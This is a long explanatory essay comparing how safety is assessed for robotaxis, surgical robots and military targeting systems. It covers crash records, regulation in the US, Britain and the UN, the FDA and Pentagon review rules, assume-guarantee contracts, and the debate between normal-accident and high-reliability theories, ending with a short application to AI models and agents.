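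This is a good argument against expecting testing to remove every hazard, but a low crash rate is still evidence of safety. Waymo's record already includes the harm from any surprises its cars have encountered, and human drivers encounter surprises too. Events that are both very rare and very harmful are a greater worry. An event that happens once per billion miles would have had about a 76% chance of not appearing in Waymo's first 271 million. At the fleet's pace in mid-2026, it would occur about once every five years, or about every six months if the fleet were ten times as large.

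### The cost of waiting

Waiting for more evidence also does harm if the machines are already safer. Kalra and Paddock warned that wrongly rejecting a safer system would needlessly prolong the risks of human driving. A later RAND modelling study, which Waymo cites, found that deploying slightly safer cars early could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) reports that the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's results to a medical trial stopped early because the treatment clearly works, but argues that confirming the trends takes billions of miles.

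Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how many serious crashes its cars prevent. The cars had three in 271 million miles, and human drivers would have been expected to have 58 over the same distance. The difference of 55 comes to about 40 a year at the mid-2026 pace. The true number is probably smaller, because Waymo's cars drive many of their miles without passengers. If private cars had carried the same passengers without those empty miles, people would have driven only about half as far and had about 29 serious crashes. Waymo's cars would then have prevented 26, or about 20 a year.

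Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, presents this reasoning alongside an objection from medicine: a drug company can't escape the rules on trials by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. This is a serious objection, because other road users never agreed to take part in a trial. But it is a stronger argument for supervision and disclosure than for keeping the cars off the road until their death rate has been proved.

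Koopman partly agrees with the case for deployment. He accepts that a company need not keep improving its cars' average safety once they are no worse than human drivers. But he also requires the company to meet other conditions, such as obeying traffic law and not shifting risk onto an identifiable group, however good that average is. The harm from delaying deployment is a weak reason to ignore these conditions, since a company can often restrict its cars in one dangerous situation, such as near school buses at certain hours, and keep most of the benefits of using them elsewhere.

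### Records in surgery and war

Surgery should be easier to assess in some ways. Hospitals already record deaths and complications, serious harm is much more common per operation than per mile, and researchers can assign patients to different treatments at random. But showing that complications are rare still takes many operations. Even if all 102 knee replacements in the Indian trial of a robotic saw went well, that would show with 95% confidence only that the complication rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 operations without a complication.

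The more basic problem is that hospitals and manufacturers often don't publish how many operations used AI, as with TruDi. The safety record of robotic surgery in general is also poor evidence that a particular piece of software is safe, because the surgeon performs most of the operation.

Weapons have the weakest public records. An air defence system would need about 300 engagements without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% of its engagements hit the wrong target. Patriot had 11 engagements in the 2003 war, and two were mistakes. Exercises can add to the total, but they are poor substitutes if everyone knows the script. Militaries also keep many of the records secret, and the Pentagon has yet to release its findings on Minab.

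Even a long safety record is less useful when an enemy can cause failures deliberately. On the road, a situation that causes a self-driving car to fail once in a billion miles usually stays rare, because few people have a reason to recreate it. In war, an enemy who discovers such a situation will try to cause it as often as possible, for example by jamming a radio link or making a missile look like an aircraft. The failure rate in earlier battles may therefore be of little use in predicting the rate in the next one.

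## What do regulators ask developers to show about the whole system?

In the United States, no federal regulator approves a robotaxi service, a robotic surgery programme or a military targeting process as a whole before people start using it. Regulators mostly review the machine. Companies, hospitals and commanders then decide how to staff it, whom to train and what data to give it. The rules that require the most evidence about staffing, training and data apply to cars and come from California, Britain and the United Nations.

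### American cars: certify first, recall later

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and can sell them without waiting for NHTSA to agree. The standards specify equipment such as brakes, lamps and mirrors. They were written on the assumption that the driver would be a person licensed by a state, so they don't test how well software drives, and a driverless car can meet every standard and still drive past stopped school buses.

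NHTSA usually has to wait for something to go wrong before it can use its main power, which is to order a recall if it finds a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It also requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its investigations can cover the whole system. The one into Waymo and school buses, for example, includes the remote staff. After a recall, the agency has to check whether the repair worked, as it is doing now with Waymo's school-bus recall.

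NHTSA also wants to test how self-driving cars drive. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, plans to define a set of "behavioral competencies" with tests to measure them, and to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency intended to ask for public comment in October 2026, but Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), which lists its recent actions as of 19 November, does not include such a request.

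Morrison wants a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes. That requires fixed, repeatable tests, which developers will know in advance. Such a test would be easy to design for a stopped school bus, but harder for a remote agent who misreads an image or for hundreds of cars that all need help during a power cut. But NHTSA's plan mentions how and where a company intends to operate, so the tests could eventually cover more than the car.

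For now, the agency is removing requirements faster than it is adding them. In June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in cars that no human will drive. In October it proposed to stop requiring manual turn-signal controls in such cars, and to standardise an optional cyan lamp that shows when a car is driving itself.

The lamp could work perfectly as a part and still change the system for the worse. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes a public comment by Maxim Vovenko, who warned that drivers might cut in front of a car they know to be driverless because they expect it to give way. But the lamp would help police and firefighters, and more than 80% of drivers in a survey that NHTSA cites wanted to be able to recognise these cars. Testing the lamp's colour and brightness cannot show which effect is larger.

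In July 2026 NHTSA also told developers to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the warning that a car that cannot interact safely with them "is a danger to the general public". This demand concerns how a fleet behaves in a city, so it is closer to a whole-system requirement than anything in the equipment standards. But it was a request, with meetings to follow, and NHTSA has not made it a rule.

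### California's permits

Some states fill part of the gap. In California, a company needs one permit from the DMV to test self-driving cars with a person at the wheel, another to test them with nobody at the wheel, and a third to deploy them. It also needs permission from the state's utilities commission to carry paying passengers.

The DMV proposed new rules in April 2025 and completed them in 2026. Under these rules, the DMV asks companies for a safety case, sets training requirements for remote staff, and can restrict part of a company's operations, for example by location or weather, without suspending its whole permit. The November 2026 ban on Waymo's freeway driving was one such restriction.

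Since 1 July 2026, California law has let police issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously, they had no driver to ticket. The company must pass the notice on to the DMV, so the regulator hears about violations that cause no crash. The notices don't cover violations that no officer sees. The same law lets emergency officials send a fleet an electronic message to keep out of an area.

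### Britain and the United Nations

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers more of the deployed system than any American rule. The government must set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must answer for how each authorised vehicle drives, including after every software update. If nobody in the vehicle is in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and deal with problems, so the regulator's licensing covers remote staff too.

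The Act also makes it a crime to give the regulator false safety information or to withhold information it needs. Government inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them, not to assign blame. Most of this is still planned, and the government expects the full scheme to start in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it announced that it would allow small taxi and bus pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit. The British scheme looks the most complete as written, but nobody yet knows how strictly officials will apply it.

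The UN regulation on automated driving systems requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to present a safety case for the vehicle. The safety management system consists of working procedures for finding and controlling risks from design to retirement, and the approval authority audits it. The authority then checks the manufacturer's claims with tests on tracks and public roads. The manufacturer must also keep monitoring its vehicles in use and report serious events.

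A UN working group approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the forum that sets international vehicle rules, which is due to vote on it in June. Such a regulation takes effect at least six months after countries are formally notified, so this one will not bind any manufacturer before 2027. It will apply only in countries that adopt it. The United States doesn't belong to the agreement under which countries accept one another's vehicle approvals, although it takes part in a parallel agreement designed to suit countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Approval covers only a type of vehicle, so each country must still decide who may run a taxi service with it and how many remote staff that service needs.

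### Surgical robots: comparison with an earlier device

The FDA reviews surgical robots before hospitals can buy them. Under the usual route, called 510(k) clearance, a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions or make the new device less safe.

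Comparing each new device only with a recent one can hide gradual change. Suppose each new surgical robot takes 10% longer to respond than the one its manufacturer compared it with, and the FDA accepts each difference as too small to matter. After five generations, the delay is 61% longer than in the original robot, and nobody has compared the newest robot with the original.

Regulators can also clear a robot for new operations. American hospitals had used Medtronic's Hugo robot in urology. Medtronic (2026) announced on 17 November that the FDA had cleared it for gallbladder removal, gastric bypass, hernia repair and other general surgery. Americans have about 3.5 million of these operations a year. The surgeons, patients and possible complications are different even if the robot is the same, and the rate of reported deaths has varied widely between specialties.

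The FDA can set extra conditions for a new kind of device. Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System*, a summary of FDA data on a miniature robot for bowel surgery, lists clinical testing and mandatory training for users and the hospital. The training requirements mean the review covers part of the surgical team, but the FDA doesn't decide which surgeons a hospital allows to operate, how it staffs the room, or whether the team practises switching to open surgery.

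### The 2026 draft guidance and what it leaves out

The FDA set out questions for public discussion in *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015), but issued what seems to be its first formal guidance on the subject only 11 years later. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) describes a 50-page draft that covers delay, control of the instruments, the surgeon's view, software, cybersecurity, clinical data, labelling and training. Guidance is advice on what to submit, so a manufacturer may take another approach if it can justify doing so.

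The draft covers robots under a practitioner's direct control or supervision. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026) explains that the draft excludes autonomous robots and remote operation, although the FDA says some of the advice may be relevant to them. Operation is remote if the surgeon's console is outside the patient's operating room, even if it is next door.

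Surgeons are already operating over longer distances. On 25 October 2026, a surgeon in Florida used a Toumai robot to remove the prostate of a patient about 56 kilometres away, while a team stood beside the patient. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *الجراحة عن بُعد*, the operation took 103 minutes and was part of a clinical study under an FDA permit, which allows research but not sale.

That success is little evidence of how well operating across an ocean would work. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a distance of 56 kilometres adds only about 0.6 milliseconds of round-trip delay. Earlier research operations linked Florida with Luanda, Angola, about 11,000 kilometres away, where the round trip takes at least 110 milliseconds. If a surgeon sees an instrument approaching an artery at 50 millimetres per second and immediately orders it to stop, it will have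 moved another 5.5 millimetres by the time the command arrives, before counting human reaction time or equipment delays.

A connection that fails partway through an operation is a harder problem. Asharq Al-Awsat recommends recording every brief interruption and training the local team to take over. El Mostrador's *Telecirugía* (2026), a Chilean opinion column, asks who would be responsible for a complication: the remote surgeon, the local team, the clinic, the telecommunications company or the robot's manufacturer. A device review can test how the robot behaves when the signal drops, but it can't show that a particular hospital's team is ready to continue the operation.

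The FDA held a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated medical robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) describes the workshop as a chance to hear from manufacturers, clinicians and patients about risks and benefits. The agenda included basic terminology, which suggests that firm requirements are some way off. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that guidance on surgical robots is among the agency's priorities for fiscal year 2027.

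Comments on the FDA's draft guidance mostly ask for fewer or clearer requirements. Targeted News Service reports that AdvaMed, the medical device industry's trade association, wants the guidance to be more risk-based and less prescriptive, and that the Cure Coalition wants the FDA to define when tests without animals count as equivalent. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups want to limit the cybersecurity requirements and have questions about how the FDA will judge simulations.

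The request about testing is reasonable, because a simulation is useful evidence only if its results match what happens in a living body. The request about cybersecurity is easier to accept when the surgeon sits in the same room as the robot. If the FDA later extends the guidance to remote surgery, the network will be part of the system, and the requested limit could leave out one of the main hazards.

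### AI software that changes after clearance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review for a significant change to a device, but for AI software it can agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for changes. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* explains that the manufacturer only has to document minor changes within the plan, while larger ones need further review. A device's performance can also change while its software stays the same, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner.

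The FDA has asked how companies should monitor AI-assisted devices. In RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, manufacturers argue that their existing quality systems are enough and oppose a new framework. Those systems can work well for faults that somebody reports, but they are weaker when a device gets slightly worse at one hospital, because surgeons may see each bad result as an ordinary complication.

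An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 suggests a different approach for devices that use generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would ask for more evidence when a device is more autonomous or its task more clinically important. It would assess devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, first with standard tests and then in clinical use. Assessment in clinical use could reveal problems in how people and software work together. The paper is meant only for discussion, and companies don't have to follow it.

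### Weapons: the military reviews itself

No outside regulator approves American weapons. The main rule on autonomy is the Defense Department's own Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. The directive does not define "appropriate", so the amount of judgment can vary with the weapon and the situation.

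Testers must show that an autonomous weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt an operator for instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and see its status. Testers must check that the safety features still work after a software change, and must test the weapon again if machine learning changes its behaviour.

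Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary can waive this if there is an urgent military need. Weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship from sudden or overwhelming attacks under a person's supervision are exempt from this review. The exemption would normally cover systems like Patriot and Aegis, which must still meet the testing requirements. The review concentrates on new weapons, but the shootdowns of friendly aircraft involved familiar ones.

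The directive does not apply to software that isn't a weapon, including decision-support systems like Maven. The missile that hits a target must be tested and reviewed, but the directive sets no standard for the database used to select the target or the time reviewers spend on each target. Other military rules cover targeting, but the civilian-harm review that might have helped at Minab was not mandatory.

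Legal reviews have a similar limit. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined it to check whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States has not joined, but its own policy requires such reviews. Reviewers ask whether the weapon is unlawful in its expected use, for example because nobody can aim it at a specific target. A Tomahawk passes easily because it is accurate, but its accuracy made the harm worse when the target was a school. Governments also rarely publish their reviews, so outsiders cannot check what the reviewers assumed about crews, data or the surroundings.

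International rules for autonomous weapons are at an earlier stage. The Science Diplomat reported that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing them, after 13 years of talks. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The talks have focused on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, so the rules may not cover software that only recommends targets.

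### How the sectors compare

The table describes American practice unless it names another country.

| Part of the system | Cars | Surgical robots | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Federal standards set no limits on where a driverless car may operate, but California can | The FDA clears a robot for certain operations, and hospitals choose the team and room | Tests must be realistic, and commanders choose where to use the weapon |
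| Human role | No federal standard for remote staff. California sets training rules, and Britain will license operators | The FDA reviews labelling and some training, and hospitals decide who operates | The directive requires "appropriate" human judgement but excludes decision-support software |
| Software changes | Companies release updates without federal approval | Significant changes need review unless they fit an agreed plan | The military must retest safety features |
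| Incident reporting | Companies report certain crashes to NHTSA | Manufacturers and hospitals report deaths, injuries and some malfunctions | Units report internally, and the military decides what to publish |
| Independent investigation | The NTSB can investigate but only recommend changes. Britain plans its own inspectors | No dedicated national investigator | The military usually investigates itself |

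## How strong is the argument for judging whole systems?

The argument is strong enough to show that tests of separate parts can't establish that a system is safe, because the parts may be dangerous in combination or in the wrong surroundings. It doesn't show that such tests are of little use.

### The argument in premises

1. Whether a deployed system causes harm depends partly on how its parts affect one another and on its surroundings.
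2. A test of an isolated part leaves out some of those interactions and surroundings.
3. What the test leaves out can cause harm even if every part passes.
4. Therefore, passing tests of every part does not establish that the system is safe.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the Mars Polar Lander alone shows that this kind of harm can happen. But the argument doesn't show how often it happens, and engineers still learn a lot about a system by testing its parts.

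Leveson sometimes goes further. The essay *System safety engineering* quotes her as writing that safety is "a system property, not a component property", which is close to the first premise. She adds that engineers must control it "at the system level, not the component level". Taken literally, this second claim is too strong, because engineers who use her method still write requirements for individual parts, such as a requirement that the brakes stay on during a computer restart, and then have to test those parts.

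Kroll and colleagues call checks on components "necessary but insufficient" for assessing a system. They are right that such checks are insufficient, but "necessary" needs some qualification, because a system can work well with a flawed component. They cite research on organisations that stay safe with unreliable equipment, and the SRT-H surgical robot completed all eight of its test operations with a fairly inaccurate planner. A component test is therefore best treated as evidence whose value depends on the rest of the system.

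### Better components do prevent accidents

A sound battery cell would have prevented the Boeing 787 fire, and consistent labelling would have prevented the Uber crash. Both facts are compatible with the modest conclusion that checking components is necessary but not enough. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents a year, of which 60 require a component error and 40 can happen without one. Halving the component errors would prevent about 30 accidents, which is a large benefit, but even perfect components would leave 40. The company needs to study the whole system to find out whether the split is 60 to 40 or 10 to 90.

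A backup part can also lead people to take more risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose booster joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. Managers launched in cold weather partly because they trusted the second seal, but it gave less protection than they thought because the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second.

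### Where does the system end?

A robotaxi is part of a fleet, and the fleet is part of a city's traffic. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a tool for verifying machines that use learned software, defines a component so that a complete system can be a component of a larger one. "The whole system" therefore has no natural limit, and critics can always accuse a company of stopping its analysis too soon.

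The best reply is that analysts should set a system's boundary according to the losses they want to prevent. Kroll and colleagues recommend including as much of the system's development, operation and management as analysts need to trace how those losses could happen. A robotaxi company trying to prevent injuries to pedestrians might examine its cars, software and remote staff. If it also wanted to prevent delays to ambulances, it would have to add its telephone line for emergency crews.

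Choosing which losses to list is still a value judgement, and a company that leaves ambulances off its list will draw a narrower boundary. But regulators can read the list and object. People who test components make a similar choice, often without writing it down. GS Yuasa, for example, drew its boundary around the 787's battery and left out the ground wire.

### Can hindsight always find a wider cause?

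*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) analysed 48 reports and other documents on the Uber crash and grouped its causes into five kinds: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning knowledge) and cultural. One problem was that staff who noticed a danger could not halt the testing. The categories are so broad that an analyst could probably find problems in all five at any company, even one whose cars have never hurt anyone. Because the study covers a single crash, it can't show which of these conditions make crashes more likely.

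Kroll and colleagues are open to the same criticism. They list rushed work and the suppression of bad news among the preconditions of disaster, and write that these preconditions are widespread in information technology. If so, they are poor predictors. Suppose 5% of companies will have a serious accident, and that 90% of those companies and 80% of the others rush their work. Learning that a company rushes its work would then raise the estimated chance of an accident only from 5% to about 5.6%.

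Investigators can test a proposed cause, though. They can ask whether changing it would have changed the outcome, as Volvo did when it simulated the Uber crash with Volvo's own braking system switched on. They can also compare companies. Others testing self-driving cars in 2018 still put two people in each car, so Uber's use of one operator was not simply industry practice. The best test is to look for causes before knowing about any accident, as one team did for the fertiliser plant. A wider cause that has passed none of these tests may still be real, but it is a weak basis for an expensive reform.

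### Who answers for a system?

When many people contribute to an accident, each can blame the others. Palantir defended itself after the Minab strike by saying that it was not responsible for the underlying data. That may be correct, but it shows how easily a supplier can limit its share of the blame when different parties are responsible for different parts of a system.

Judging parts separately can protect suppliers even more. Kroll and colleagues cite Madeleine Clare Elish's analysis of the Air France flight 447 crash. The autopilot had not malfunctioned under the terms of its certification, so only the pilots were left to blame. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame the way the front of a car absorbs an impact. Prosecutors charged the Uber operator with negligent homicide, although the software had also failed to identify Herzberg.

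A system-level explanation can support accountability if it records who could have changed each condition and what they knew. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, argues that divided responsibility can provide effective checks when roles and powers to intervene are clear. Divided responsibility becomes dangerous when no role covers something important. Preventing this in a targeting system means deciding before the first strike who must check how old the data is.

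Organisations with good safety records often avoid blaming individuals so that staff will report mistakes. That makes sense for an honest error, but much less sense when a manager conceals a known danger.

### Is the assessment too costly to finish?

A system with 50 parts has 1,225 pairs of parts and 19,600 groups of three, and the weather and the people involved add more combinations. Vin and colleagues also point out that any change to a system invalidates earlier tests of it as a whole, which is a serious problem for a company that often updates its software.

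An assessment of a whole system can't check everything, just as tests of a pedestrian detector can't cover every possible pedestrian. In both cases, engineers have to decide when they have enough evidence. Starting from the losses helps them ignore most of the 19,600 groups. They can also divide the work so that evidence about separate parts adds up to a conclusion about the whole.

### When part-by-part assurance adds up

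An assume-guarantee contract states that a part will deliver a certain result if certain conditions hold. Outside those conditions, it guarantees nothing. Engineers can combine such contracts into a valid argument for safety if three things are true:

- Every part satisfies its contract.
- Another part, or the surroundings, meets each part's conditions.
- The guarantees together imply the safety requirement for the whole system.

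Vin and colleagues apply this to a simplified car that brakes automatically when it gets too close to the car in front. It measures distance with a radar, a laser and a camera. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The camera, which uses machine learning, has no guarantee. The software uses the median of the three readings.

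Suppose the car in front is 30 metres away. The radar measures 30.5 metres, the laser 29.6 and the camera, wrongly, 80. The median is 30.5. Whatever the camera's reading, the median always stays within the range of the other two, so it is accurate whenever both of them are. The researchers proved this instead of testing it. The proof covered 35% of the situations in their simulation, so they could spend all their testing time on the other 65%.

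After eight hours of simulation, the combined method guaranteed, with 99.8% confidence, that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59% of situations. Testing the system as a whole for the same time guaranteed 91.55% at the same confidence, which the combined method exceeded after only 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying beside a wall, the combined method guaranteed 99.81% after eight hours, compared with 99.61% for whole-system testing.

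Writing proofs is also getting faster. The researchers spent a lot of time writing the car's proofs by hand, but Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote the drone's in a few minutes. Separate software checked the proofs in both cases.

These guarantees are far too weak for a real car, since at 94.59% a violation could still occur in about one situation in 18. They also apply only to the simulation. The improvement came from assuming that the sensors meet their manufacturers' specifications, but Kroll and colleagues warn that accepting a manufacturer's own failure rate can give a false sense of control.

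The method does avoid one common mistake. If two parts satisfy their contracts with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both do so with probability of at least

p₁ + p₂ − 1.

If one part satisfies its contract with probability 99% and another with probability 98%, their failure probabilities add up to 3%, so both satisfy their contracts with probability at least 97%. This holds even if the two parts tend to fail together, whereas multiplying the probabilities would require their failures to be independent. But adding failure probabilities becomes useless when there are many mediocre parts. For 100 parts that each satisfy their contract 99% of the time, it guarantees only that the probability of all of them doing so is at least zero. If each does so 99.99% of the time, that probability is at least 99%.

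Contracts are also insufficient if information changes meaning as it passes from one part to another, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. Suppose a detector measures distance from a camera on the roof, but the planner treats the figure as the distance from the front bumper. Both parts could satisfy their contracts while the car stops 2 metres too late. The paper argues that engineers may not need to verify the complete system again if the meaning is preserved and an updated part satisfies the same contracts as the old one.

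That would answer much of the objection about cost, but only if someone has written down the right conditions. For example, a contract would have caught Waymo's school-bus fault only if it had stated what the rule for clearing a bus's path required of the software's predictions. Someone must also show that the guarantees together make the system safe, so using contracts is still a way of judging the whole system.

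### The difficulty with learned perception

Such contracts are hardest to write for learned perception. A radar manufacturer can state a minimum width for the car ahead, but nobody can fully describe the images on which a neural network will work. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a "perception contract", which gives a range of possible outputs for each true situation. The range must include everything the perception software might output, and the controller must keep the car safe for any output in that range.

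Engineers can prove the condition about the controller mathematically, but they can check the condition about the perception software only against data. An unusual kind of glare could therefore produce an output outside the range. Experts also have to decide in advance which operating conditions, such as rain or fog, the contract will cover.

Miao and colleagues used the idea to correct errors while a simulated car was following another vehicle. For each reading, their software works out which true situations could have produced it, then acts on the most dangerous one. For example, if a reading of 30 metres could mean a true distance of 22 to 35 metres, the car behaves as if the distance were 22. They tested the software on 45 scenarios in which perception errors had made the car unsafe. The software kept the car safe in 33 of them and increased the average journey time in those by only 2.8%.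 They suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the range of situations it considered had left out some possible ones.

Other researchers often leave such conditions unstated. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers that offer formal guarantees for machines controlled by software. They gave each assumption one or more labels, of which only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception and 53.8% concerned the mathematical models. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare, even though the machines often used such networks. The survey excluded research on how people interact with these machines, so it offers little help in writing a contract for a remote agent or a console crew.

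### Are some accidents inevitable?

Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators can't foresee or directly observe. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) quotes his definition of tight coupling: "there is no slack or buffer or give between two items". A small fault can then spread before anyone understands it. At Three Mile Island, operators disbelieved some of their instruments because the readings did not fit their idea of how the plant could behave.

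Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin looked instead at organisations that seemed to avoid such accidents. They studied air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and flight operations aboard US Navy aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), which reported on the carriers, accepted that experience supported the idea of normal accidents, but argued that these organisations did dangerous work every day with very few failures.

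The organisational psychologist Karl Weick and his colleagues later identified habits that such organisations share. Their staff constantly look for signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, prepare to recover from surprises, and defer to experienced people.

UNIDIR reproduces a comparison by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near misses with nuclear weapons and found Perrow's view more convincing.

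| Issue | Normal accidents | High reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | They add complexity and encourage risk-taking | They can make a reliable system from unreliable parts |
| Safety as a goal | It competes with other goals | It comes first |
| Training | Nobody can rehearse an accident they have not imagined | Constant practice keeps operations reliable |
| Past accidents | Denial and poor reporting prevent learning | Organisations learn by trial and error, and from simulations |

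They also disagree about who should make decisions. Perrow thinks complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control, and an organisation can't have both. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, describes organisations that use different lines of authority in normal, busy and emergency periods. That is a plausible answer if everyone knows which one is in force, but confusion about a battery's firing mode contributed to the second Patriot shootdown.

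The evidence is weaker than either side suggests. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but these totals don't account for how much the Navy flew, and better aircraft must explain some of the drop. The studies of carriers also took place in peacetime, whereas the USS Gettysburg was defending a carrier in combat after very little practice with the rest of its group.

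Leveson, Dulac and colleagues criticise both theories. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. He placed manufacturing among the safer industries, but many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents, which would make his theory circular.

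Air traffic control is a poor counterexample to Perrow for a different reason. Its designers made it loosely coupled by dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes, so it doesn't show that good habits can make a tightly coupled system safe. Still, it shows that engineers can often choose how tightly coupled a system will be, so calling accidents inevitable for a whole industry goes too far.

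"Inevitable" can also mean different things for one plant and for a whole industry. If each plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, a single plant will probably operate for 40 years without one, but an industry with 400 plants has a 33% chance of at least one in any given year. Perrow's prediction could therefore be right for the industry even if most managers never see an accident. Both sides give reasons to think that a change in design or organisation can reduce the 1 in 1,000 risk, which is what matters for policy.

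The three sectors differ in how much time they allow for responding to a failure. A robotaxi on a quiet street can usually stop and wait, but a surgeon with a bleeding patient or a crew facing a missile has to keep acting. UNIDIR expects many autonomous weapons to be both complex and tightly coupled. It also doubts that a culture of reliability among operators will be enough when the weapon acts mostly out of their sight and an enemy is trying to make it fail.

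### Applying these ideas to AI in general

Kroll and colleagues extend the argument to AI models by treating benchmark scores as component tests. One of their examples is software that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. The software judged how ill patients were by the cost of their care. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. A test of how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

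They come closer to the stronger claim when they write that many approaches to AI safety, including training models to behave as desired and adding filters, confuse safety with better functionality. This undervalues tests of the model. If 1,000 products use the same model, a dangerous fault in it may appear in all of them, and testing the model once is an efficient way to find it. But such a test can't show whether a nurse will notice when a medical chatbot recommends the wrong medicine.

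*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI development now fits the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger disaster, in which a practice that breaks safety rules gradually comes to seem normal because no disaster follows. A period without disasters is some evidence of safety, but very little if such disasters are rare.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* is more cautious about using Perrow's theory. It argues that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI deployment has to describe the interactions that could cause harm there, not just call the deployment complex.

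Such an interaction could occur between AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that an error can spread through a group of agents that are very similar and trust one another. Making the agents more independent should help, but the paper also warns that they may fail at their shared task if they communicate too little. Engineers face the same compromise in other systems. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues note that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, which is one reason engineers don't use them everywhere.
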